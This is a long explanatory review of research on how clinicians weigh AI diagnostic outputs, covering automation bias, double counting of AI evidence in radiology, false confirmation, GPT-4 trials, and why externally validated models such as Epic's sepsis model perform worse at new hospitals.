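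The residents' categories were correct in 72.7% of answers when the AI estimate was suitable and 62.0% when it was wrong. The difference of 10.7 points has a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 21.6, so this is only weak evidence that the estimate changed how residents interpreted the same findings. The effect on their choice of management, such as a biopsy or a routine annual check, was clearer. They chose correctly in 84.0% of answers with a suitable estimate and 67.3% with a wrong one.

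Some residents apparently understood the findings but followed the AI anyway. When the AI's estimate was wrong, residents still chose a correct category in 93 of 150 answers, but in 19.4% of those 93 (about 18) they chose management that followed the wrong estimate. For example, a resident might correctly classify a lesion as suspicious but recommend only a follow-up scan because the AI displayed a low risk.

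The paper describes it as a delegation of responsibility, in which trainees use the AI's estimate for reassurance. Fear of missing a cancer could also contribute, since a resident who thinks a lump is benign may order a biopsy if the AI displays a high risk. But caution can't be the whole explanation, because following the wrong estimate for a cancer meant doing too little. In those cases, residents early in their training chose the correct management in only 48% of answers, compared with 92% when the estimate was suitable.

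The residents often suspected the AI estimate when it was wrong, but sometimes followed it anyway. Their median confidence in it was 2 out of 5 when it was wrong and 4 when it was suitable.

Some of the 18 plans might have been wrong without the AI's influence, because residents chose the wrong management in 16% of answers even when the AI estimate was suitable.

### When the AI agrees with a mistake

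Clinicians may also interpret an AI output in light of what they already believe. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) studied this in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, using the same task and number of pathology experts as the anchoring experiment. The experts' final estimates were closer to the AI's figure when that figure resembled their own mistaken first estimate. The experts also became more confident when the AI agreed with them.

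Part of this pattern would appear without any bias. A pathologist who ignores the AI and repeats her first estimate will still give an answer close to the AI's whenever it agrees with her. The same problem affects a study by Rosenbacke that the paper cites, in which doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, almost none of the doctors revised it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. Many of these doctors would presumably have kept their diagnosis without seeing any AI output.

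Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen the link between the AI agreeing with experts and experts following it, but the link weakened. One possible reason is that hurried experts relied more on the AI even when it contradicted them. The two pathology papers may well use the same experts' estimates, so they should not count as two independent findings about time pressure.

### Residents' own reasons

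In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) asked ten radiology residents why they changed their answers. The residents first gave a BI-RADS category and a confidence score for each of 223 breasts. Four weeks later, they reviewed the same images alongside their earlier answers and the output of a commercial AI tool. If they changed anything, they had to choose one of three reasons.

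| Reason | Changed the category (216 readings) | Changed only their confidence (325 readings) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI highlighted an overlooked finding | 36.6% | 5.5% |
| Trust in the AI over their first judgement | 32.4% | 83.4% |
| Other or unclear | 31.0% | 11.1% |

More than a third of the 216 category changes came from a useful second look at a place the resident had missed. In another third, the resident noticed no new finding and changed the category out of trust in the AI. Overall, 131 changes brought the resident closer to the category that two expert radiologists had agreed on, and 80 took the resident further away.

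The confidence-only changes look more like reassurance. The residents rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 70.0% of readings before they saw the AI output and 81.3% afterwards, while their exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%.

The 83.4% figure needs some care, because "trust in AI over initial judgment" oddly describes a case in which the resident kept the first category. A resident who felt reassured because the AI agreed had no better option. People have limited insight into their own reasoning, so a resident who sincerely reports an overlooked finding may have started to see it as suspicious only because the AI marked it. Residents might also have become more confident just from seeing the images again, and the experiment had no second reading without AI to check this.

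### Taking fluency for accuracy

Colleagues often sound hesitant when they are unsure, so the way they speak can be a rough guide to their confidence. An LLM can write equally smooth prose whether its diagnosis is right or wrong. A clinician who treats fluent writing as a sign of a correct diagnosis will therefore sometimes trust a wrong one.

Rosbach and colleagues warn that the humanlike style of chatbots can lead to undue trust. This worry is reasonable, but the experiments covered so far do not test it. The AI in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment displayed percentages and marked cells. The breast imaging residents saw estimates from an LLM, always in the same standard sentence. In their trial, Qazi and colleagues varied whether ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors, not how well they were written.

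These studies leave at least three claims about clinicians open:

- that they accept more wrong advice when the wording is polished
- that a written diagnosis persuades them more than a bare label or number
- that a fluent answer makes them think of fewer alternatives

The nearest evidence is that doctors resisted an LLM's wrong answers much less often when it gave a supporting citation. This shows that presentation can matter, but a citation is an appeal to evidence rather than a matter of style.

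To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers could give doctors the same diagnosis, with the same reasons and at the same length, in either polished or clumsy prose. The reasons need to match because fluent answers usually contain more explanation, which may have its own effects. Some of the diagnoses would also have to be wrong. Polished prose would be helping doctors if it led them to accept more of only the right diagnoses, but making them less critical if it led them to accept more of the right and wrong ones alike.

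### One error, several labels

The names for these biases overlap. Conti, Capetti and colleagues, in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, illustrate anchoring with a radiologist who is concerned about fine spikes at the edge of a lesion but reports it as probably benign after seeing the AI's low malignancy score. A biopsy later finds cancer. The example would illustrate automation bias equally well, and it doesn't fit the usual definition of anchoring very well because the radiologist's own concern came before the AI's score.

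Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring as one facet of automation bias and use movement towards the AI as an indicator of both. This is sensible, but it means that the measure cannot be used to tell the two apart. Different experiments could better separate the possible causes.

| Possible cause | What researchers could do | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring | Display a number that clinicians know to be random | Their estimates still move towards it |
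| Reduced searching | Point out the finding that the AI missed | Most of the errors disappear |
| Reading findings to fit the output | Ask clinicians to describe the same finding beside a right or a wrong output | Their descriptions change with the output |
| Fluency | Give the same advice in polished or clumsy wording | They accept polished advice more often, even when it is wrong |

Several causes can also contribute to the same error. A low risk score might make a radiologist search less and, if she still notices a faint shadow, interpret it as normal tissue.

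The same shortcuts can also lead to right answers. In the eye-tracking experiment with the national screening readers, the AI put three marks on one normal mammogram, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall when they read it without AI, but only two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured the readers, just as a low score can falsely reassure a reader when the cancer is real.

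## How do clinicians weigh AI predictions against their own judgement?

Clinicians usually move their estimates towards an AI prediction, but often by the wrong amount. In a large experiment, radiologists gave an accurate AI too little weight. They also treated its output as independent evidence, although the AI had analysed the same X-ray they were reading. The predictions made some of their answers better and others worse, with no gain on average.

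### An AI that beat most radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For each possible finding, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present, and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

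The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and displayed a probability for each finding. It used only the image, whereas radiologists normally also have a clinical history, which includes the referring doctor's notes, vital signs such as pulse and temperature, and laboratory results. Every radiologist in the study worked under four conditions, with the AI's predictions, with the clinical history, with both, and with neither.

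| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Without history** | X-ray only | X-ray and AI prediction |
| **With history** | X-ray and history | X-ray, history and AI prediction |

Most of the radiologists saw each patient only once. But 33 assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between assessments of the same patient, and another 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. For these two groups, the researchers could compare a radiologist's answers about the same patient under different conditions.

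Many chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the participants. It beat 89% of them at spotting collapsed lung tissue but only 43% at spotting air around the lung. An ideal combination of a radiologist's estimate and the AI's would have scored 0.88.

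Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%. But it brought their answers no closer to the panel's on average, whereas seeing the clinical history brought them 4.0% closer. Hostility to the AI is unlikely to explain this, since only 16% said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate. The radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI.

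### Where the AI helped and where it did harm

The average combines two opposite effects. The radiologists' answers moved closer to the panel's when the AI gave a probability near zero, but when it gave an intermediate probability, such as 40%, their answers moved further away and they made more wrong decisions.

Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the cases by the radiologists' assessments without AI. The AI helped when the radiologists were unsure and did harm when they were confident that a finding was absent. The evidence for this pattern is weaker because, as with the pathologists' estimates, some of the change would probably have occurred at a second reading without AI. Sorting by the AI's probability avoids this problem because that probability is the same at every reading.

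A radiologist who correctly combined the AI's prediction with her own judgement would do no worse on average for seeing the prediction, because she could ignore it when it added no information. The radiologists did do worse when they saw middling probabilities, so they were combining the evidence wrongly.

### The belief-updating formula

The researchers describe the mistake in terms of odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 30% means odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. According to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, new evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio. This is how many times more likely the evidence is if the finding is present than if it is absent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the formula then gives each source a weight:

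log [p / (1 − p)] = b × log L + d × log [q / (1 − q)]

q is the radiologist's probability without the AI, p is her probability with it, and L is the likelihood ratio she attributes to the AI output. For a perfect reasoner, b and d both equal 1, and L reflects only what the AI output adds to what she already knows.

Radiologists can depart from this ideal by choosing the wrong weights. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation neglect when b is smaller than d, meaning that the radiologist gives the AI's evidence less weight than their own. They call it automation bias when b is larger than d.

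They can also get L wrong. A radiologist and an AI that examine the same image often respond to the same features, so her estimate already includes some of the AI's evidence. If she uses the likelihood ratio that the AI output would have on its own, she counts that evidence twice. The paper calls this signal dependence neglect.

Automation neglect alone could not explain the harm. If a radiologist gives her own estimate full weight and the AI's new evidence too little, her estimate moves in the right direction but not far enough. She gains less than she could, but she never makes a worse decision than she would have made without the AI. Double counting, however, can move her estimate too far, or even in the wrong direction.

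The researchers estimated the weights from the 68 radiologists who read the same patients with and without AI. In the best-fitting version of the formula, the radiologists treated the AI output as independent of their own reading, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so they made both mistakes. The researchers also tested whether radiologists reported the higher of the two probabilities, perhaps for fear of liability. This fitted less well, and it cannot explain why radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI gave a probability near zero.

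How much weight radiologists give an AI tool may depend on how long they have used it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) examined hospital records on blood clots in the lung and found that radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first but 12% by the second year.

### A worked example

Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of pneumonia at 30%, which is odds of 0.43. The AI output, taken on its own, is four times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. If she treats the output as independent evidence, she multiplies her odds by 4 to get 1.71, or a probability of 63%.

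But the AI's output may be based mainly on a cloudy patch that she has already taken into account. Suppose the output therefore justifies multiplying her odds by only 1.5. Her odds should then rise to 0.64, a probability of 39%.

Now suppose she distrusts the AI somewhat and gives its apparent evidence half weight, so b is 0.5 and d is 1. Halving a logarithm means taking a square root, so the factor of 4 becomes 2 and she arrives at 46%. She has still moved too far, even though she underweighted the evidence as she sees it.

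| How she treats the AI output | Factor applied to her odds | Final probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores it | 1 | 30% |
| Counts only what it adds | 1.5 | 39% |
| Treats it as independent, at half weight | 2 | 46% |
| Treats it as independent, at full weight | 4 | 63% |

With a weight of 0.26, the average in the experiment, she would reach 38%, which is almost exactly right. A low weight can therefore be a reasonable correction for double counting, so "neglect" is a slightly unfair name for it. But the same discount cannot suit every case.

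It fails completely when the AI output seems to support one conclusion but actually supports the opposite. About 15% of the readings in the experiment were positive for the broad findings, so an AI output of 30%, twice the usual rate, looks like evidence that the finding is present. Taken alone, that output multiplies the odds of the finding by about 2.4, assuming the AI's probabilities match how often findings occur.

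If a radiologist is already at 60% because of a suspicious shadow, and a good AI that has processed the same shadow gives only 30%, she may have reason to become less sure. If the correct adjustment were to multiply her odds by 0.7, she would drop to 51%. Treating the 30% as independent evidence would instead raise her to 78% at full weight, or to 65% at a weight of 0.26, which is a smaller error but still in the wrong direction.

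Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the apparent and real evidence pointed in opposite directions in 22.5% of cases. The table shows how the radiologists' distance from the panel's answer changed when they saw the AI output. A negative change means an improvement. The distance runs from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.22 overall.

| Effect of treating the AI output as independent | Share of cases | Change in distance from the panel |
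| --- | --- | --- |
| It makes the evidence look weaker than it is, or equally strong | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| It makes the evidence look stronger than it is | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| It reverses the direction of the evidence | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to almost exactly zero, which matches the lack of an average gain. The fitted formula correctly predicts the direction of all three changes but badly underestimates the improvement in the top row, which it puts at 0.018. The grouping depends on each radiologist's unaided estimate, so natural variation between readings may explain some of the pattern.

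Because of these mistakes, the researchers favour leaving most cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone. They add that this may not hold for generative AI. Individual results also varied widely around the average, and 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, examined which radiologists benefit from AI. Across 15 findings in the same data, many of them rare, accuracy rose from 90.09% to 90.61% with AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more. This makes sense, because weighing an AI's prediction against your own judgement requires some idea of how good your judgement is. However, the effect was small, about half a percentage point for a typical difference between radiologists, and the analysis cannot show that improving radiologists' self-knowledge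 would help them use AI better.

### Does the formula describe other people?

If people follow the formula, the same evidence should move those whose beliefs are close to 50% the most and those who are nearly certain less, which can be tested. For example, evidence that multiplies the odds by 4 takes someone from 50% to 80%, but someone at 5% only to 17%.

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, found the opposite in 60,252 pairs of answers from 377 US residents. The participants judged whether people in photographs were over 21, saw an AI recommendation of "more likely" over or under 21, and could then revise their answer. They changed their answers most when the AI contradicted a belief they had held with near certainty, and hardly at all when it confirmed one. Two other rules fitted these answers better than a formula of the kind Agarwal and colleagues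 used. Under one of them, people who disagree with the recommendation move part of the way towards the nearest belief that agrees with it, and people who already agree don't change their belief.

These participants were lay people responding to a plain recommendation, whereas the radiologists were experts who saw a probability. The result doesn't overturn the radiology findings, but it is a reason not to assume that 0.26 and 0.88 apply beyond that one experiment. A clinician who sees only an "abnormal" flag may revise her opinion quite differently from one who sees "40%".

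### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Treating the AI as independent also makes its agreement look more reassuring than it is. Suppose a doctor answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and an AI answers 90% correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 72 questions in 100 and both are wrong on two, so an answer they share is right 97% of the time. If the AI errs only on questions the doctor also gets wrong, both are right on 80 and both are wrong on ten, so a shared answer is right only 89% of the time.

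*AI and XAI Second Opinion* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "false confirmation" for cases in which an AI wrongly supports a clinician's wrong decision. Such errors are hard to detect because there is no disagreement to prompt a second look. Some ethicists had proposed using AI for second opinions and consulting another doctor only when the AI clearly disagreed, which would leave false confirmations unchecked.

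*Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024) gives figures for 109 doctors who had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The doctors diagnosed each lesion first alone, then at least two weeks later with an AI that explained its diagnosis.

| Doctor's first diagnosis | AI diagnosis | Cases | Doctor's final diagnosis wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
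| Right | Right | 853 | 58 |
| Wrong | Right | 359 | 160 |
| Right | Wrong | 146 | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 150 | 131 |

The doctors' wrong diagnoses fell from 509 to 413 with the AI's advice. The AI was wrong only 296 times, so the doctors would have made fewer errors by always copying it. Nearly a third of the remaining errors (131 of 413) were false confirmations, in which the doctor was already wrong and the AI failed to correct the mistake. When the AI was right, the doctors corrected 55% of their wrong diagnoses.

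In the study by Wies and colleagues, the AI was wrong in 29% of the cases that the doctors first got wrong and in only 15% of those they got right, probably because some lesions are misleading for everyone. If the errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong about 100 times instead of 150. Wies and colleagues describe the doctors' and the AI's correctness as independent because the doctors made their first diagnosis without advice. This means the AI didn't influence those diagnoses, but it doesn't make the errors statistically independent.

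Agreement from the AI can be harmful if it leads a clinician to stop checking her decision. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, a doctoral thesis, Rosenbacke (2025) asked the 11 doctors in the ear-infection study mentioned earlier to think aloud, and reports that they did not look for more information when the AI confirmed a wrong decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, an earlier study of skin images, dermatologists who made the same mistake as the AI kept their diagnosis 99% of the time. Their confidence moved in opposite directions depending on whether the AI agreed with them.

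Doctors who receive wrong AI advice can become more confident even as their accuracy falls. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study of general practitioners, wrong advice lowered the share of correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points.

Some AI systems may be especially likely to confirm clinicians' mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment in which people agreed more with an AI that made humanlike errors than with an equally accurate one whose errors were not humanlike. A chatbot may also repeat a doctor's own opinion if she includes it in her question. In a small sample of cases in *From Tool to Teammate*, an AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had received them first, and 3% of the time when it had not.

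### Doctors with GPT-4

A trial from late 2023 had a result resembling automation neglect. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4, an OpenAI LLM, as well as their usual references. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, while doctors had a median of 76% with it and 74% without it (adjusted difference 2 points, 95% confidence interval −4 to 8).

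The doctors would apparently have scored far higher if they had accepted everything GPT-4 could offer, but the trial doesn't show that they saw good advice and rejected it. The researchers tested GPT-4 alone with a carefully refined prompt, along with the full case and the questions. The doctors wrote their own prompts, and nine of the 25 in the GPT-4 group had used an LLM at most once before, so some probably never got the answers that the researchers did. The scoring also gave points for listing the findings for and against each diagnosis, which may have favoured GPT-4, because an LLM can do this quickly and a doctor short of time may skip it.

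GPT-4 is several generations old, so its scores are of historical interest, but the gap between what an AI can produce and what its users get from it could persist with better models.

The same AI did help doctors with a different task, deciding how to manage complex cases. In a trial summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, 92 doctors weighed up tests, treatments and risks in five such cases, and those with GPT-4 did significantly better than those with only conventional resources. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports that they still did no better than GPT-4 alone.

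That paper's own experiment tested whether doctors would change an answer they had already given. Fifty doctors watched a video of an actor, either a white man or a Black woman, describing chest discomfort, and answered four multiple-choice questions. After the doctors first answered two of the questions, the researchers showed them a response from GPT-4 prepared in advance. For the other two, the doctors could question GPT-4 themselves. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% for the white patient and from 63% to 80% for the Black patient.

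The doctors had plenty of room to improve. On the opening question, only 12% initially chose the correct option, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. GPT-4 also received a written description of a subtle change on the patient's ECG, which the doctors had to spot for themselves. Goh and colleagues think the description made little difference, since the patient's risk category was the same with or without it. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the gain could have come from a second attempt.

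The experiment shows that doctors were willing to revise their decisions, which is good only if the advice is right. When the researchers entered the same case again in May 2024, GPT-4 sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of a visit to the emergency department. Doctors who had readily accepted the correct answer might have accepted this one too.

### Why studies find both too much reliance and too little

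A clinician who gives every AI output the same moderate weight will underuse the accurate ones and still rely too much on the wrong ones. The low weight on the AI in the chest X-ray experiment therefore need not conflict with the mammography experiment, in which wrong categories misled even very experienced radiologists. A study will mainly show the missed benefit if most of its outputs are accurate, and the harm if many are planted errors.

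Studies that record a first answer can measure both in the same people.

| Study | Wrong answers corrected when the AI was right | Right answers abandoned when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 223 dermatologists classifying skin images | 10% | 14% |
| 109 doctors diagnosing melanoma | 55% | 44% |
| 46 doctors answering medical questions with an LLM | 64% | 35% |

The top row shows results for the dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025). They corrected 139 wrong answers but changed 82 right ones to wrong, so their accuracy improved by only about one percentage point. The doctors in the other two rows were much more willing to change their minds. As a result, they improved more but also made many more new errors.

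Differences in the tasks may explain some of this. The dermatologists had an average of 15 years' experience and had just committed to an answer. Doctors in the melanoma study made their two diagnoses at least two weeks apart, so they had less reason to defend the first one, and some would have changed it even without the AI. The form of the answer also matters, because a radiologist with a slider can move a little towards the AI, whereas one who has to pick a BI-RADS category can only keep her choice or switch to another category.

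Whether clinicians benefit from changing their diagnosis to match an AI's depends on how accurate the AI is. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians accepted 79.2% of the AI recommendations that contradicted them, and their final diagnosis was correct in 95.9% of those cases. When they rejected the recommendation, they were correct only 31.7% of the time. Overall, clinicians corrected 384 wrong diagnoses and abandoned 46 correct ones for wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the clinician's original diagnosis, so following its advice cannot have caused the error.

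Some studies can detect only one kind of error. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, every AI output was correct, so the study could not detect over-reliance. Researchers often invent the AI's advice, however, to include enough mistakes. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, of which 12 used simulated AI and only two took place in real clinics.

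How the advice reaches clinicians probably also matters. In the 2023 trial, doctors had to ask GPT-4 for help, while in the chest-pain study a ready-made answer appeared on screen for half the questions. Radiologists in the mammography experiment saw a suggested category with every image. Jackson and colleagues found one study in which clinicians agreed more often with an AI that told them what to do than with one that only gave them information.

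Smaller changes to the display have less certain effects. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection, radiologists working without AI reported an abnormality in 51.4% of readings of eight cancer-free X-rays. The figure was 86.0% when the AI wrongly labelled the X-rays abnormal, and 80.5% when a box also marked the suspicious region. The difference between the two displays could be due to chance, though a box might help radiologists to see that nothing is there.

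## Why can a well-tested model be wrong for a particular patient?

A test shows how often a model was right for the patients in the test. The next patient may come from a hospital where the disease is rarer, belong to a group that the test hardly covered, or have a blood result missing from the record. The developers may also have trained the model to predict something slightly different from what the clinician wants to know. The output usually looks the same in all these cases, so clinicians need to know something about the data behind it to judge how much to rely on it.

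### What "90% accurate" leaves out

Suppose an AI tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. A hospital clinic uses it on 1,000 patients, 20% of whom are ill, and a screening programme uses it on 1,000 people, 1% of whom are ill.

| | Hospital clinic (20% ill) | Screening programme (1% ill) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct flags | 180 of 200 ill people | 9 of 10 ill people |
| False alarms | 80 of 800 healthy people | 99 of 990 healthy people |
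| All flags | 260 | 108 |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 8% |

The tool gives the right answer for 900 of the 1,000 people in each place, so it is 90% accurate in both. But a clinician who remembers only that figure may think that anyone the tool flags has a 90% chance of being ill. The chance is 69% in the clinic and 8% in the screening programme, where 11 out of 12 flags are false alarms. Accuracy alone doesn't show that a tool is useful, since software that labelled everyone in the screening programme healthy would be 99% accurate.

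A flag multiplies the odds of illness by nine (90% divided by 10%) in both places, so it is equally strong evidence in each, and only the odds before the flag differ.

An estimate for a particular patient should start from her own risk. A woman who comes to the screening programme with symptoms is more likely to be ill than the average participant, so 8% would be too low for her.

### The Epic sepsis model

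Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that makes hospital records software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a patient with the condition a higher score than a patient without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

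In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which is a test on patients from places or times that the developers did not use to build the model. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that it covered 38,455 hospital stays. The results appear in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a review of 22 such studies by Patel, Crusco and colleagues. The AUROC was only 0.63. At the study's alert threshold, the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases (sensitivity 33%), and about seven in eight of its positive results were false alarms (positive predictive value 12%). Its specificity was 83%.

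Across nine other hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. One likely reason is that very ill patients often have a fast pulse and abnormal blood results even without sepsis, so those who do have it are hard to distinguish. Sensitivity and specificity can also change with the patients, although the example of the clinic and the screening programme kept them constant.

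Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The first version was a formula with fixed weights, whereas the second combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. For the comparison below, the researchers set the new version's alert threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

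| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold (score from 0 to 100) | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best AUROC but only the third-best positive predictive value, because sepsis was rare there. If sepsis had been as common there as in Oregon, about half of MetroHealth's positive results would have been correct.

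The same score also means different things in different places. A score of 20 is above the threshold at Michigan and well below it at the other three, so a doctor who changes jobs could easily misjudge it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. A clinician who reads the score as a probability wrongly assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

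All four health systems had retrained the new version before using it, so the results don't show how well it works without retraining. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original. The 2021 findings are therefore out of date for many hospitals but still relevant to others.

### Patients unlike those in the data

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the patients clinicians use it on. It can affect a small group of patients even when the model works well on average. Epic's model for predicting unplanned hospital readmissions usually had an AUROC of about 0.7 in the studies that Patel and colleagues reviewed. Among 467 patients receiving antibiotics by injection or drip outside hospital, its AUROC was 0.51, about the same as guessing.

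A model can also perform worse on the patients a particular doctor treats than it does on average. Dutta and colleagues tested the new sepsis model, after local retraining, on 198,494 visits to a group of hospitals in Massachusetts. The overall AUROC was 0.89, but among patients whom the emergency department admitted to hospital it was 0.75. About two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, and someone with a sprained ankle, for example, is fairly easy to distinguish from someone with sepsis. A ward doctor needs the model to find sepsis among people who are all ill enough to be in hospital, which is harder.

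At a new hospital, a model may still rank patients well but flag too many or too few of them. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two models on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. At Stanford, the first model's average AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks patients, fell only from 0.857 to 0.824, but its sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, or one of 121 cases.

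A well-tested model can miss patients with oedema at a new hospital if it gives nearly everyone there a lower score. Those patients may still have the highest scores, but few of them reach a threshold that the developers chose for other patients. Adjusting the threshold might solve the problem, but only after someone notices it.

Some models work well outside the places where they were developed. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health, in the emergency departments of a community health system and found an AUROC of 0.906 to 0.960. Epic's model for predicting whether patients will deteriorate had an average AUROC of 0.79 in external validations, almost the same as the 0.80 in Epic's own tests. A model may therefore work well in a new place, but clinicians can't tell whether it will from the developer's figures alone.

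A model that is fair to different groups of patients at one hospital may not be fair at another. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes research in which researchers retrained imaging models to reduce differences in performance between groups of patients. The differences reappeared when they used the models on patients from other hospitals.

### Labels that measure the wrong thing

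Developers train a model to predict a label, which is the answer recorded for each past patient. If the label differs from what clinicians care about, the model can do well in tests and still mislead them.

When Epic first tested its sepsis model, it defined sepsis by billing codes. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers who ran the 2021 validation did not dispute Epic's analysis but thought this definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A billing code may establish that a patient had sepsis at some point during a stay, but a doctor needs a warning before it develops.

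The first version also used antibiotics as a predictor, which Wong and colleagues mention as a possible reason for its poor results. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards partly reflects her suspicion. If she treats the score as independent confirmation, she counts the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did in the chest X-ray experiment.

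Clinical definitions of sepsis also differ. Dutta and colleagues compared the new model's scores with three of them, using the same patients and scores each time. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in research and 0.85 under one for public health surveillance.

Poor labels can also make a model look worse than it is. Software extracted the NIH labels from radiologists' reports, whereas five radiologists agreed on the label for each Hanoi X-ray. Both models that Chapagai and colleagues tested had a higher AUROC on the Hanoi X-rays than on the NIH's, and the researchers think the cleaner labels may explain the difference.

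### Shortcuts

A model can learn from anything in the data that helps to predict the label, even if it is not a sign of the disease. The best-known case in imaging involves pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so a drain in the image helps to predict the label. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who trained a model on NIH X-rays. Its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without.

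The model did best on patients with a drain, who had less need of it because they usually had a diagnosis already. This is easy to miss in an overall result. In the NIH test images that Pedersen and colleagues used, 63% of the X-rays with pneumothorax also showed a drain, but a doctor in an emergency department is more interested in the other 37%.

Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap in a newer model, MedCLIP, whose AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. It is hard to know how far to trust this result, because software had labelled the drains in the images without pneumothorax. Of the five images the researchers looked at, three labelled as having no drain clearly had one.

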